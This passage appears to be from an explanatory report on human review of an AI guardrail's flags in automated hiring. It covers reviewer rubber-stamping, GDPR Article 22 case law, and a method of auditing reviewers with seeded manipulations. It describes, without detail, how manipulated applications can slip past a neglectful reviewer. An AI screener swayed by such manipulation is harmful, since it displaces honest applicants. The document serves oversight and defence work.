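A reviewer can neglect flags by releasing every verdict, which lets Carla's manipulated shortlisting through and makes the guardrail useless, or by confirming every flag as deception, which rejects Leila. Experiments on reviewers who defer to a model's advice suggest that both kinds of neglect are plausible.

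Under the GDPR, a click to confirm a rejection may not be enough to make the decision human. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a barristers' chambers, describes the word "solely" in Article 22 as a long-standing concern, and the SCHUFA judgment does not specify how thorough a review must be. In influential but non-binding guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's privacy regulators said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A Dutch appeal court took a similar view in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. The ruling is a useful parallel for flagged applicants, but it does not bind courts in other countries.

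The legal risk also depends on which way the reviewer errs. Releasing Carla's shortlisting doesn't harm her, so she has no reason to complain under Article 22. The applicant she displaces might have one, but would have to discover what happened and show that an automated ranking caused the loss. Leila would have a much simpler case. An employer worried only about lawsuits could be tempted to release every flagged verdict, which would defeat the security purpose of the review.

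The share of verdicts a reviewer releases doesn't show whether they actually examined the cases. If four of 104 flags are real manipulations, a perfect reviewer would release 100 verdicts, and a reviewer who never opened a file would release all 104. To tell them apart, an employer needs the findings recorded for each case and the reviewer's results on known manipulations mixed into the queue.
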